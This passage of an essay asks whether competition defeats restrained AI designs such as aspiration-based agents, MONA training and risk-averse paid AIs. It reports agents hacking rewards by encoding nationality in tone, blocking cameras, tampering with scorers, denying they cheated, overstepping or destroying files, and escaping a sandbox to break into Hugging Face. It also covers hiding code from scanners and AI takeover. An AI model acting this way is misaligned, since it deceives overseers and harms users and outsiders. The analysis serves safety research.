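SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed this kind of goal in detail. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) calls such goals aspirations. The project's researchers doubt that anyone can write down an objective that is safe to maximize, so they want agents that meet constraints instead.

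*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The user specifies a set of acceptable average results, such as ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. The agent works out which results would still be achievable after each possible action, selects some candidate actions, and picks one at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result within the acceptable set. It then adjusts its target based on what happened and repeats the process.

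Suppose the shop's owner wants sales to rise by 7–9% on average. A small promotion would raise them by 5% and a large discount by 10%. If the agent chooses the discount 60% of the time and the promotion otherwise, the average rise is 8%. When there are many such combinations, the agent can use explicit safety criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest, for example, avoiding situations in which the agent could make its environment very unpredictable, and staying close to the behaviour of a trusted default policy. An aspiration-based agent can therefore look for safer plans, provided it can identify them with its criteria, whereas a quantilizer relies on dangerous plans being rare.

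Good criteria are hard to write. In one of the project's toy examples, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could pick at most six a day. One rule meant to discourage extreme behaviour made it pick six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. A similar rule made it pick none for four days, two on the fifth, and six on each of the last two. The researchers blamed the rules' one-step horizon and proposed rules with longer horizons. They also recommended treating safety criteria as loose preferences, since an agent that strictly optimized a flawed criterion would recreate the original problem.

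The algorithm calculates the achievable range, which gives an owner some of the information needed to set a threshold. With a single measure such as sales, it finds both the policy that minimizes the measure and the policy that maximizes it, so the agent saves no computing by holding back. The range also includes whatever dishonest plans could achieve, so the owner still has to judge how much of it honest plans could reach.

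Commenters objected that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not maximization. An agent that wanted only a few trillion paperclips might still eliminate people who could shut it down. Heitzig replied that the system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps with a human jury to approve its plans. Heitzig added that the project considers aspirations a potentially necessary part of safety, not a complete solution. Heitzig concedes a good deal here, since much of the protection would then come from the refusals and the jury.

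Another commenter cited mathematical arguments that satisficers and quantilizers also tend to seek power. Heitzig answered that these arguments seem to assume an agent that chooses at random among acceptable plans, whereas an aspiration-based agent could use its safety criteria to avoid gaining power. The answer is plausible, but it depends on a measure of power that an agent can calculate in a complex environment, and the project was still working on one.

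Delegation remains a problem too. A target range gives the agent a reason not to hire a service that would push sales too high, but the agent could still hire one that maximizes the chance of sales landing within the range. SatisfIA describes a rule against causing other agents to maximize as beyond the project's current scope.

The design is also far from competing with commercial agents. Dima and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and in which it never returns to an earlier state. They report that preliminary experiments with learning look promising, at least for a single measure. SatisfIA also assumes that programmers must write the core decision algorithm by hand so that training can't turn it into a maximizer. This rules out an agent that consists only of a large neural network, so a developer might have to give up much of what makes current agents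 easy to build. The user would still set the target range, and could move it to the very top of what is achievable, which only a maximizing plan could reach.

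## Limits on time horizon, scope and risk

A sales target or a fixed fraction q limits how well an agent does its job, so Google DeepMind's researchers doubted that such designs would be worth the lost performance. A developer could instead limit the agent's ambition, meaning how far it reaches beyond the task and how much it will risk to get more, without limiting its effort. The shop's agent might look for the best promotion it can find but turn down a gamble that could give it control of every shop in the region. The owner never asked for control of other shops, so this limit should not make the agent less useful to the owner.

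In practice the two kinds of limit overlap. Some jobs need long plans, large changes or big risks, and a limit on whichever one a job needs makes the agent worse at that job.

### Rewarding each step by approval

Millidge pointed out that no company would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead. Many would pay for one that plans a year ahead, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that limits planning at this shorter range.

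Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximize the total of its present and future rewards, so the agent learns to take actions now that raise its reward later. Some of these actions can be preparation for cheating. Suppose the shop's agent writes the bookkeeping rules in January and records the sales for the rest of the year. A rule that counts unpaid orders as sales earns the agent no reward in January, but it lets the agent inflate its figures every month afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "multi-step reward hacking" for cases like this, where an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

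At each step, ordinary training favours the action that maximizes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are the next ones, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action that maximizes

r₁ + A,

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

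An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, because an overseer will approve of steps that look useful for later. But it learns only plans whose purpose the overseer can see. A shop owner would see no use in counting unpaid orders as sales, so the agent would gain nothing by proposing it, even if the owner never suspected fraud.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks.

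| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Correct but very easy tests, followed by bad programs | Harder tests and better programs, with less reward |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then accept or reject it | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application | Decisions about as good as possible without the nationality |
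| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks | Pushing in one block |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, and both methods gave the agent the same reward at each step. In the artificial loan data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. It scored higher than the MONA agent, so a lender choosing by score would have chosen the agent that discriminated.

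MONA earned less measured reward in these tasks but lost nothing that the user wanted. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that cheating would increase the reward. They also told the programming model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. The results therefore don't show how much MONA would lose where the reward is accurate.

An agent trained with MONA could perform much worse than one that optimizes fully. In Go, the rules define winning perfectly, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that top players first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent could hardly have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved of it.

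### How much foresight costs

The loss depends on how well the overseer can predict what will work. Suppose the shop's owner forecasts the year's sales after each choice the agent might make, assuming good choices from then on, and is never wrong by more than $500. An agent that always takes the choice with the best forecast loses at most $1,000 per choice, because the forecast could be $500 too high for the choice it takes and $500 too low for the best one. Over 12 monthly choices, it loses at most $12,000. This limit rises with the number of choices, so the loss could be largest on long jobs, where buyers most want an agent that plans ahead.

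Most of a good plan for the year would probably make sense to the owner, who can see why the agent should order stock before December or keep a reliable supplier happy. But if closing on Saturdays raised annual sales, an agent trained on outcomes could discover this, while an agent trained with MONA would need an overseer who already suspected it.

A developer can reduce the loss by paying for better foresight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or even whole research projects as sources of approval, since no customer is waiting for results during training. The developer bears this cost once, and the owner of the finished agent doesn't have to approve each step.

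Easier ways to reduce the loss weaken the protection. One is to let the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. In the block-pushing task, a longer horizon could make up for an overseer's poor foresight, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Another is to base approval on results. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the loan model finish each case and used its score as the approval, the agent went back to encoding nationality. As with a loosened threshold, a vendor could make either change and still advertise the system as restrained.

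The method also limits scope, because it does nothing about cheating that takes only one step. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage alone. For the shop, that might mean judging one email at a time instead of a whole mailing campaign. Farquhar and colleagues expect that very capable systems may need quite short steps, so this limit could tighten as agents improve.

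In January 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it for the systems of the day, which they thought could do only limited harm, and recommended closer monitoring instead. They expected monitoring to become less reliable. In one of their examples, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer then uses the scanner's alarms as a training signal, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach the agent to do this, because compressing the code wouldn't make its plan look any better to the overseer. A buyer who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures might accept some loss of performance to avoid them.

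### An AI that prefers small, safe payments

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose limiting an AI's willingness to take risks. They worry that an AI may end up with goals its developer never intended and try to seize control to achieve them. The developer could pay it to cooperate instead. But if the AI values every dollar equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will cooperate only in exchange for more than half the universe.

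They suggest training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. Their main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is its utility, a measure of how much it values that wealth. Utility is 0 with no money, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $400, and it never goes above 1.

Suppose this AI starts with nothing and thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Winning is worth almost exactly 1, however much the AI wins, and losing is worth 0, so the expected utility of rebelling is 0.5. The developer offers x dollars for cooperation, but the AI sees only a 51% chance that the developer will keep the promise. It cooperates if

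0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so $394 is enough. If the AI were 90% sure of getting paid, $82 would be enough. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough, so the proposal offers no protection against an AI that is almost certain it would win.

The $394 is the present value of all future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments are about 10 cents a day. An AI that writes 100 tokens a second produces 8.64 million tokens a day, so its wage is about 1.2 cents per million tokens. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that this is roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charged for their best models in 2026.

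They recommend paying AIs tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case the developer has misjudged the AI, and because AIs may deserve decent pay. Paying a hundred times the minimum would come to about 10% of the price, and paying a thousand times the minimum would roughly equal it. They reply that an aligned AI would spend its wages on things people value. That may well be true, but the developer would still have paid the money, and a rival that paid its AIs nothing could charge less.

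The cost also depends on how risk-averse the AI is. The number 0.01 in the formula sets the degree of risk aversion, and for a second AI it is 0.000001.

| | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payment that the AI values as highly as a 50% chance of $2,001 | $69 | $1,000 |
| Payment needed in the example above | $394 | $3.94 million |
| Daily wage | About 10 cents | About $1,000 |
| Wage as a share of 2026 prices, at 100 tokens a second | 0.1% | About 1,000% |

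The second AI treats everyday gambles much as a business would, but it would cost about ten times what customers now pay for its output. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a day's work by a superintelligent AI would be worth far more than $1,000, and that a developer could defer much of the pay. The developer could then perhaps afford the wage, but would still be at a substantial disadvantage against a rival with similar AIs and no wage bill. An AI even more risk-averse than the first one may prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly.

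### Whose money the AI is careful with

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an agent that would trade a 50% chance of $2,001 for $69 could still be useful in business, because it is careful only with its own money and an employer can design its pay so that it takes sensible risks with the firm's. They compare it to hedge fund traders, most of whom are risk-averse about their own wealth, but whose employers set salaries and bonuses to encourage them to take more risk with the fund's.

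This works in simple cases. Suppose a safe promotion would raise the shop's profit by $4,000, while a bold one has an even chance of raising it by $10,000 or by nothing. The bold promotion is worth $1,000 more on average. If the agent gets 1% of the extra profit, it chooses between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100, which it values at $38, so it picks the safe promotion. If it gets 0.01%, the choice is between 40 cents and an even chance of $1. The agent is almost indifferent to risks that small, so it picks the bold promotion.

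The owner could also keep the 1% rate and raise the bonus for a big success from $100 to $110. But if the safe promotion paid the agent $70 or more, no bonus would get it to accept a 50% chance of getting nothing. So low commissions are cheaper and more reliable here, provided the agent treats its own money and the shop's differently.

Early experiments give some reason to doubt this. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, including the formula with 0.01. They then trained four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if they had been given that description. In the two Gemma models, the caution spread strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about a user's money. The spread to new situations is encouraging for safety, but customers would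 not want it to affect decisions about their own money at all.

The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. In the test for this, it turned down every favourable bet for which the formula gives accepting and refusing nearly equal value. All four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which could be a drawback in an agent used for long projects. Dhoot and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the model and the amount of training, so better methods may remove some of these side effects.

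Some commercial models already show milder caution. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a small gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, and roughly 15% when the expected value was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million. The researchers suspect that the models may have learned this from human behaviour in their training data. An owner who tests such an agent with a small budget may find it more cautious than expected once it controls the whole business. The AI in Thornley and MacAskill's main example is far more cautious and would settle for a certain $70 over an even chance of $20 million or nothing.

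They also argue that an AI that values each extra dollar less need not work less hard as it gets richer, because this kind of utility function describes only which gambles the AI prefers. Rich people often work less for an extra dollar because they mind the effort, and developers might be able to train AIs not to mind it. Forethought's newsletter distinguishes this proposal from a quantilizer, since an AI with diminishing utility can still maximize expected utility. It can put all its effort into earning its wage even if it would gain very little from having the whole universe. The logic is sound, but experiments are needed to show whether training can produce an AI that keeps effort and ambition this separate.

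Risk aversion could still make an AI less obedient. If the AI cares about human welfare for its own sake, it may refuse a useful instruction that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that paying the AI makes refusal less likely, because it can spend the money on softening a catastrophe. If it expects to receive and spend its pay in at least 90% of catastrophes, it will accept about a tenfold increase in the risk. But an instruction could easily multiply a tiny risk by 1,000, so the AI might still refuse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend combining risk aversion with following instructions, and advise against combining it with unconstrained welfare maximization.

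### Work that is hard to judge

Critics of the proposal object that payment can only secure work as good as the employer can measure. The shop's owner can count the money in the till, but a developer that asks an AI for alignment research may be unable to tell a sound plan from one that merely looks sound. A misaligned AI could submit the latter and still be paid.

Thornley and MacAskill mainly propose paying the AI later, once people can judge its work. In their example, good research would eliminate the AI's 50% chance of a successful rebellion, and the AI again believes it has a 51% chance of being paid. If the developer can pay only after five years, it has to raise its offer from $394 to $633. They also suggest auditing parts of the work in depth and having another AI argue against it.

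The sums stay small, but they depend on a demanding condition. The AI must think that good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work is to lead to either a successful rebellion or the payment. Suppose bad work leaves a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, and the developer mistakenly pays for it in a tenth of the remaining cases. Bad work then gives the AI a 55% chance of a good outcome, so a payment with a 51% chance of arriving can't compete, whatever its size. Deferring payment allows more time to judge the work, but somebody must eventually be able to tell good work from bad.

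This is a bigger problem for safety research than for most products, since an owner usually learns fairly soon whether a promotion sold anything. It also affects risk-neutral rivals, because a misaligned AI that values every dollar equally has the same reason to do bad work, and nobody could pay it enough to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill imagine asking an AI to settle a mathematical question when the answer would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while a risk-averse one would accept $1.99. If AIs turn out to be misaligned, a developer might therefore get more useful work from risk-averse ones.

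### Satisfying cheap preferences

A related proposal is to give an AI what it already wants, as long as nobody catches it undermining human control. Training by reward may produce an AI that cares about getting high scores, which a developer can provide for almost nothing. The developer would find out what the AI wants by offering it choices. Unlike risk-aversion training, this doesn't try to change the AI's preferences. It gives the AI less reason to cheat or rebel for something it could have had anyway.

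Suppose the developer previously scored the shop's agent from 0 to 100 on results. Under the new arrangement, the agent gets 98 points for any honest attempt and up to 2 more for results. Faking its sales figures could gain it at most 2 points and would risk 98.

The agent may also work less hard. For example, an extra hour spent fixing the shop's website might raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, while the agent dislikes the extra work as much as losing 1 point. The hour was worth 20 points under the old scoring, so the agent would keep going, but it is now worth only 0.4 points, so the agent stops.

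Some people who commented on the proposal saw no reason to expect any loss, while others thought the loss would almost certainly make the proposal unworkable. An agent that cared only about its score would work as hard as before, since 2 points are still better than none. The loss arises if an agent also has other preferences, such as a dislike of long tasks, that its desire for points used to outweigh.

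Those other preferences could also be good ones. An agent that is anxious about its score may spend its effort on whatever the grader will notice. If its score is secure and it also wants to help, it may do the job properly, which would be especially valuable when the work is hard to check. But if it secretly wants power, satisfying its desire for points leaves it freer to pursue power. The proposal is therefore safest where developers have good evidence that an AI's unwanted preferences are all easy to satisfy.

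The direct cost is usually small, though not always. For example, an AI might insist that the developer actually calculate a training update from each reward, even if nobody uses the updated model. Doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the AI, by one estimate.

Before selling an agent, developers can measure how much effort it loses on ordinary tasks by running it with and without the guaranteed score. Further training might restore the effort, but it might also lead the agent to weight the last 2 points so heavily that the first 98 are no longer enough. A vendor could also make more of the score depend on results. In the shop example, raising that part from 2 points to 10 would make the extra hour worthwhile again, but it would also multiply the reward for successful cheating by five.

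## What buyers of AI systems have rewarded

How tightly a vendor sets such limits will depend partly on its customers. Premise 2 of the objection from competition is that buyers notice and care when restraint makes a system perform worse. So far, users have complained both that language models do too little and that they do too much.

### Complaints about lazy models

In late 2023, many users thought that GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the latest version of ChatGPT, had become "lazy". *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reports that when users asked for a piece of code, GPT-4 might write a little and tell them to fill in the rest. Digital Trends quoted a user who had asked for a table, got only the first three lines, and blamed OpenAI's safety work.

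OpenAI responded on 8 December in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that any laziness was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix. It added that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such patterns. In February, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an update and said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy".

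This is good evidence that buyers object when a product visibly does less than they asked, and that a vendor will work to fix it. It's weaker evidence about how buyers would respond to restrained optimizers. A customer who gets half a program finds out at once, because it doesn't run. A quantilizer would normally deliver a whole program that was somewhat worse than the best one, and few customers would see the better one. OpenAI's remark about how long people take to notice also suggests that they could miss a small loss in quality for months. Complaining is also easier than leaving, so many of the people who complained may have gone on paying.

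The episode does give vendors a separate reason to worry, because at least one user assumed that safety was the cause even though nobody at OpenAI had decided that GPT-4 should hold back. If a company advertised a restrained model, users might blame the restraint for every disappointing answer, including those it did not affect.

### Complaints about overeager agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, have drawn the opposite complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from 2025 and 2026. It classes 1,566 of them, or 43%, as overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user asked for or allowed. It also labels 622 reports as destructive action, and a report can have both labels. About four fifths of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, but 618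 did real harm and 121 did severe or irreversible harm.

Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model did the labelling. The project also searched for misbehaviour, so we can't use its figures to judge whether overeager agents annoy more people than lazy ones do. METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems, keeps a smaller catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with some deception.

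The two complaints are compatible. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug completely fixed and the rest of the program left alone. Buyers seem to want full effort on the task and little done beyond it. This puts designs that limit effort, such as a fixed sales target, at a disadvantage, since customers may call them lazy. Limits on scope fare better because they would prevent much of what the other group complained about.

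Buyers will probably notice laziness sooner than cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, even though they could recognize that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

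A customer will know the same day if an agent leaves a function unfinished, but may not find out for months if it rewrites a test so that a broken function passes. So even if buyers disliked both faults equally, they would put more pressure on vendors to fix the first. Only 45 of the reports in the collection concern tampering with tests, which fits this explanation, although tampering may just be rarer.

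### What more effort buys

Customers can already choose how hard some models work, so it's possible to estimate what they would lose by choosing less effort. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) is a September 2026 comparison made for the Rails Foundation, which supports the web framework Ruby on Rails. The AI agents' task was to add 20 features to an application called Fizzy. Each model made 60 attempts at its default effort and 60 at the highest setting. The table gives results for six of the eleven models.

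| Model | Success, default | Success, maximum | Cost of 60 runs, default | Cost of 60 runs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% | $150 | $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% | $548 | $1,146 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 32% | $591 | $902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 28% | $45 | $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% | $1.69 | $29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 23% | $175 | $191 |

The total bill for all the models rose from about $2,250 to $4,100. Astra gained 11 successful runs for about $23 extra each, which is probably less than an hour of a programmer's time, so most firms would pay it. Opus gained four at about $78 each. Fable gained none, although it cost twice as much and a typical run took 45 minutes instead of 23.

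Luna did much worse when it stopped early. At its default setting, it spent three minutes on a run, guessed, and never succeeded. At maximum effort, it spent 19 minutes, ran the application's tests five times as often, and came within three successful runs of Fable at a fortieth of the price. No customer who needed these features built would choose the default setting at any price.

A buyer who picks the setting marked "maximum" may get little extra reasoning. That setting produced three to eight times as much reasoning per step in OpenAI's models, but about 60% more in Opus and only 3% more in Gemini.

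Smaller differences are hard for any one buyer to detect. If effort made no difference to Astra and all the runs were independent, chance would still produce a gap of 18 points or more about one time in 20. A buyer would need roughly 1,560 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual standard of statistical significance. At Astra's cost per run, that comes to about $20,000. A small firm is unlikely to spend this much to find out whether a restrained agent is slightly worse.

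Published rankings partly remove this protection, because one tester's results reach every buyer. Rankings can also exaggerate small losses. A restraint that lowered Fable's score by 5 points would drop it from joint second to joint fourth, although a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

All of this concerns what a sensible customer would buy. A vendor could learn what customers actually buy by counting how many pay for maximum effort and how many return to the default after seeing the bill. A better test would offer the same model at the same price with and without a particular restraint.

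### Scores that are worth nothing to the customer

In the Rails comparison, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, initially succeeded in 37% of its runs at maximum effort for only $15, which would have put it second overall. But Kryukov and colleagues read the records and found that it had used illegitimate means in 22 of its 60 runs, including 14 of its 22 successful ones. When they closed off those means and ran the model again, it succeeded in 17% of runs, for $33.

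Its method depended on how the test was set up and wouldn't have helped a customer who wanted a new feature. A customer who trusted the first result would have expected to pay about 70 cents per completed feature, but the second result puts the price at $3.30.

If a rival had sold an otherwise identical model that refused to cheat, that model would have scored about 17% from the start, and buyers would have thought it less than half as good. They would have penalized the restraint even though they lost nothing by it. This is the same problem as overoptimization, except that here the flawed proxy misleads the customer as well as the system. Premise 2 can therefore be true of measured performance when premise 1 is false of real performance.

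Careful testers can correct such mistakes, as Kryukov and colleagues did before ranking the model. While investigating, they also found an error that had made some models look worse than they were. Their grading had restored the application's old tests, which sometimes failed even when a feature was complete, so they regraded every run.

### Capable models that rarely cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents cheat. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another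 team was still using.

The next table shows these rates beside the Rails results at the highest effort. In three of the five rows, Gray Swan tested a newer version of the model.

| Model in the Rails comparison | Success | Model in Gray Swan's test | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
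| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17% | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

On these figures, a buyer doesn't have to choose between a capable model and one that rarely cheats. The margins of error are wide (for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not wide enough to explain the gap between Astra and Grok. Gray Swan has some interest in persuading people that cheating matters, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. But the developers who buy them presumably think the results are worth having.

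However, as with the vending results, the models differ in too many ways for the table to show how much restraint lowers any one model's success rate. If training a model not to cheat lowered its success rate from 58% to 53%, it would still be far ahead of a model that cheats freely and succeeds 17% of the time, and the table would look just as encouraging. A company with more money can also afford to improve both honesty and capability.

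*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes closer to measuring that cost. It plants detectable opportunities to cheat in ordinary computing tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them, to test whether a warning reduces cheating. If a warned model cheated less and completed just as many tasks honestly, that would be good evidence that this restraint has no such cost.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, but Kryukov and colleagues checked all 2,300 of their recorded runs and found no deliberate breach attempt by any model except DeepSeek's. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, OpenAI's models did worse than at least one of Anthropic's. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. These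 are older models, so the ranking may have changed, or it may depend on the test.

An agent's teammates also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, who could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A customer who chooses a model for its low cheating rate may see much more cheating when running a hundred copies together.

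Still, developers seem able to reduce cheating without making models less capable. The Decoder reported that AISI concluded that training techniques have a substantial effect on cheating, and that it doesn't just follow from capability. OpenAI's record is consistent with this. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any public model it had evaluated, according to Forkast. A few months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, and we can't tell whether OpenAI was responding to customers, to bad publicity or to its own worries.

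We can infer little from this about satisficers or quantilizers, because refusing to cheat is different from stopping at a plan that is good enough. An agent that never cheats can still search without limit for the best legitimate plan, while a satisficer may stop at a mediocre honest plan or accept a dishonest one.

Astra's successor almost never cheated in Gray Swan's test, yet Astra gained 18 points from working harder on the Rails features. If a developer had restrained Astra by fixing its effort at the default level, customers would have lost those 18 points without getting a more honest system.

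### What too little restraint costs

People other than customers can also penalize a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

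California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state also calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

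The court has not decided the case, so its eventual cost is unknown. But the suit matters for the objection from competition because Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents rather than a customer, and buyers had little direct reason to punish OpenAI for the break-in. A lawsuit can make the developer bear part of a cost that would otherwise fall entirely on outsiders.

Whether that makes restraint profitable depends on what restraint costs and on how likely and how expensive a case would be. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit and restraint would cost it 4% of that, or $40 million. If a lack of restraint creates a 10% chance each year of a case costing $500 million in payments, legal fees and lost business, the expected cost is $50 million a year and restraint is cheaper. With a 5% chance, the expected cost is $25 million, which is less than the cost of restraint. If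 restraint cost 25% of profit, a 10% chance of a case would justify it only if the case cost at least $2.5 billion.

Bonta also says that OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive. If courts accept this kind of claim, it will become riskier for a vendor to loosen a threshold while still advertising the product as restrained. The vendor could keep the threshold tight, but it could also make fewer promises.

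A lawsuit also requires somebody to notice the harm and trace it to the developer. Hugging Face noticed a break-in, but a stranger who gets a false invoice from a small shop's agent may pay it by mistake or throw it away, and is unlikely to call a lawyer either way.

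## Whether markets eliminate firms that do not maximize

A developer that loses some customers, or earns less than its rivals, may stay in business. Premise 3 of the objection from competition is that competition is strong enough to displace whoever bears the cost of restraint. Since about 1950, economists have debated the more general claim that markets eliminate firms that don't maximize profit.

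### The argument from survival

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument that markets eliminate firms that do not maximize in 1953. He accepted that managers may act out of habit or even at random. But he argued that firms that happen to maximize their returns will prosper and expand, while others will shrink unless they keep getting money from outside. He concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as if they all maximized. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) quotes a similar argument by Stephen Enke, who thought that under active competition only firms that optimized completely or almost completely would survive.

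Alchian (1950) argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. The firm's success depends on the competitors it actually has. In a race, Alchian writes, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers who happened to pick that road are still moving, whether or not they are good drivers.

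Alchian also warns against treating long survival as evidence of skill. If a million pairs of people tossed a coin once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the two players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Likewise, if one unrestrained AI developer succeeded, that wouldn't prove that its lack of restraint was the cause. Rivals might copy the lack of restraint anyway, since Alchian expects firms that can't tell what works to imitate whatever successful firms have in common.

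Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a doctoral dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the results of simple industry models depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Richard Nelson and Winter later built a model in which maximizers take over. According to Blume and Easley, prices in this model are fixed and every firm has the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and firms that use it grow fastest by reinvesting their earnings.

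One problem, which Nelson and Winter recognized, is that the most profitable strategy may change with market conditions. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley showed that when the growth of firms changes prices, the market may never stabilize, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The same could happen with restrained AI. Sending forty emails a day may be profitable while only one shop's agent does it, but once every shop's agent does, customers may prefer the shop that writes once a month.

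### Two firms in one market

A small example illustrates how much competition it takes to drive a restrained firm out of business. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 100 minus their total output, so each firm's most profitable output is half the difference between 100 and the other firm's output. If both maximize, each produces 33.3 units. The table also gives the results if the first firm commits to a different output and the second chooses its most profitable response.

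| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
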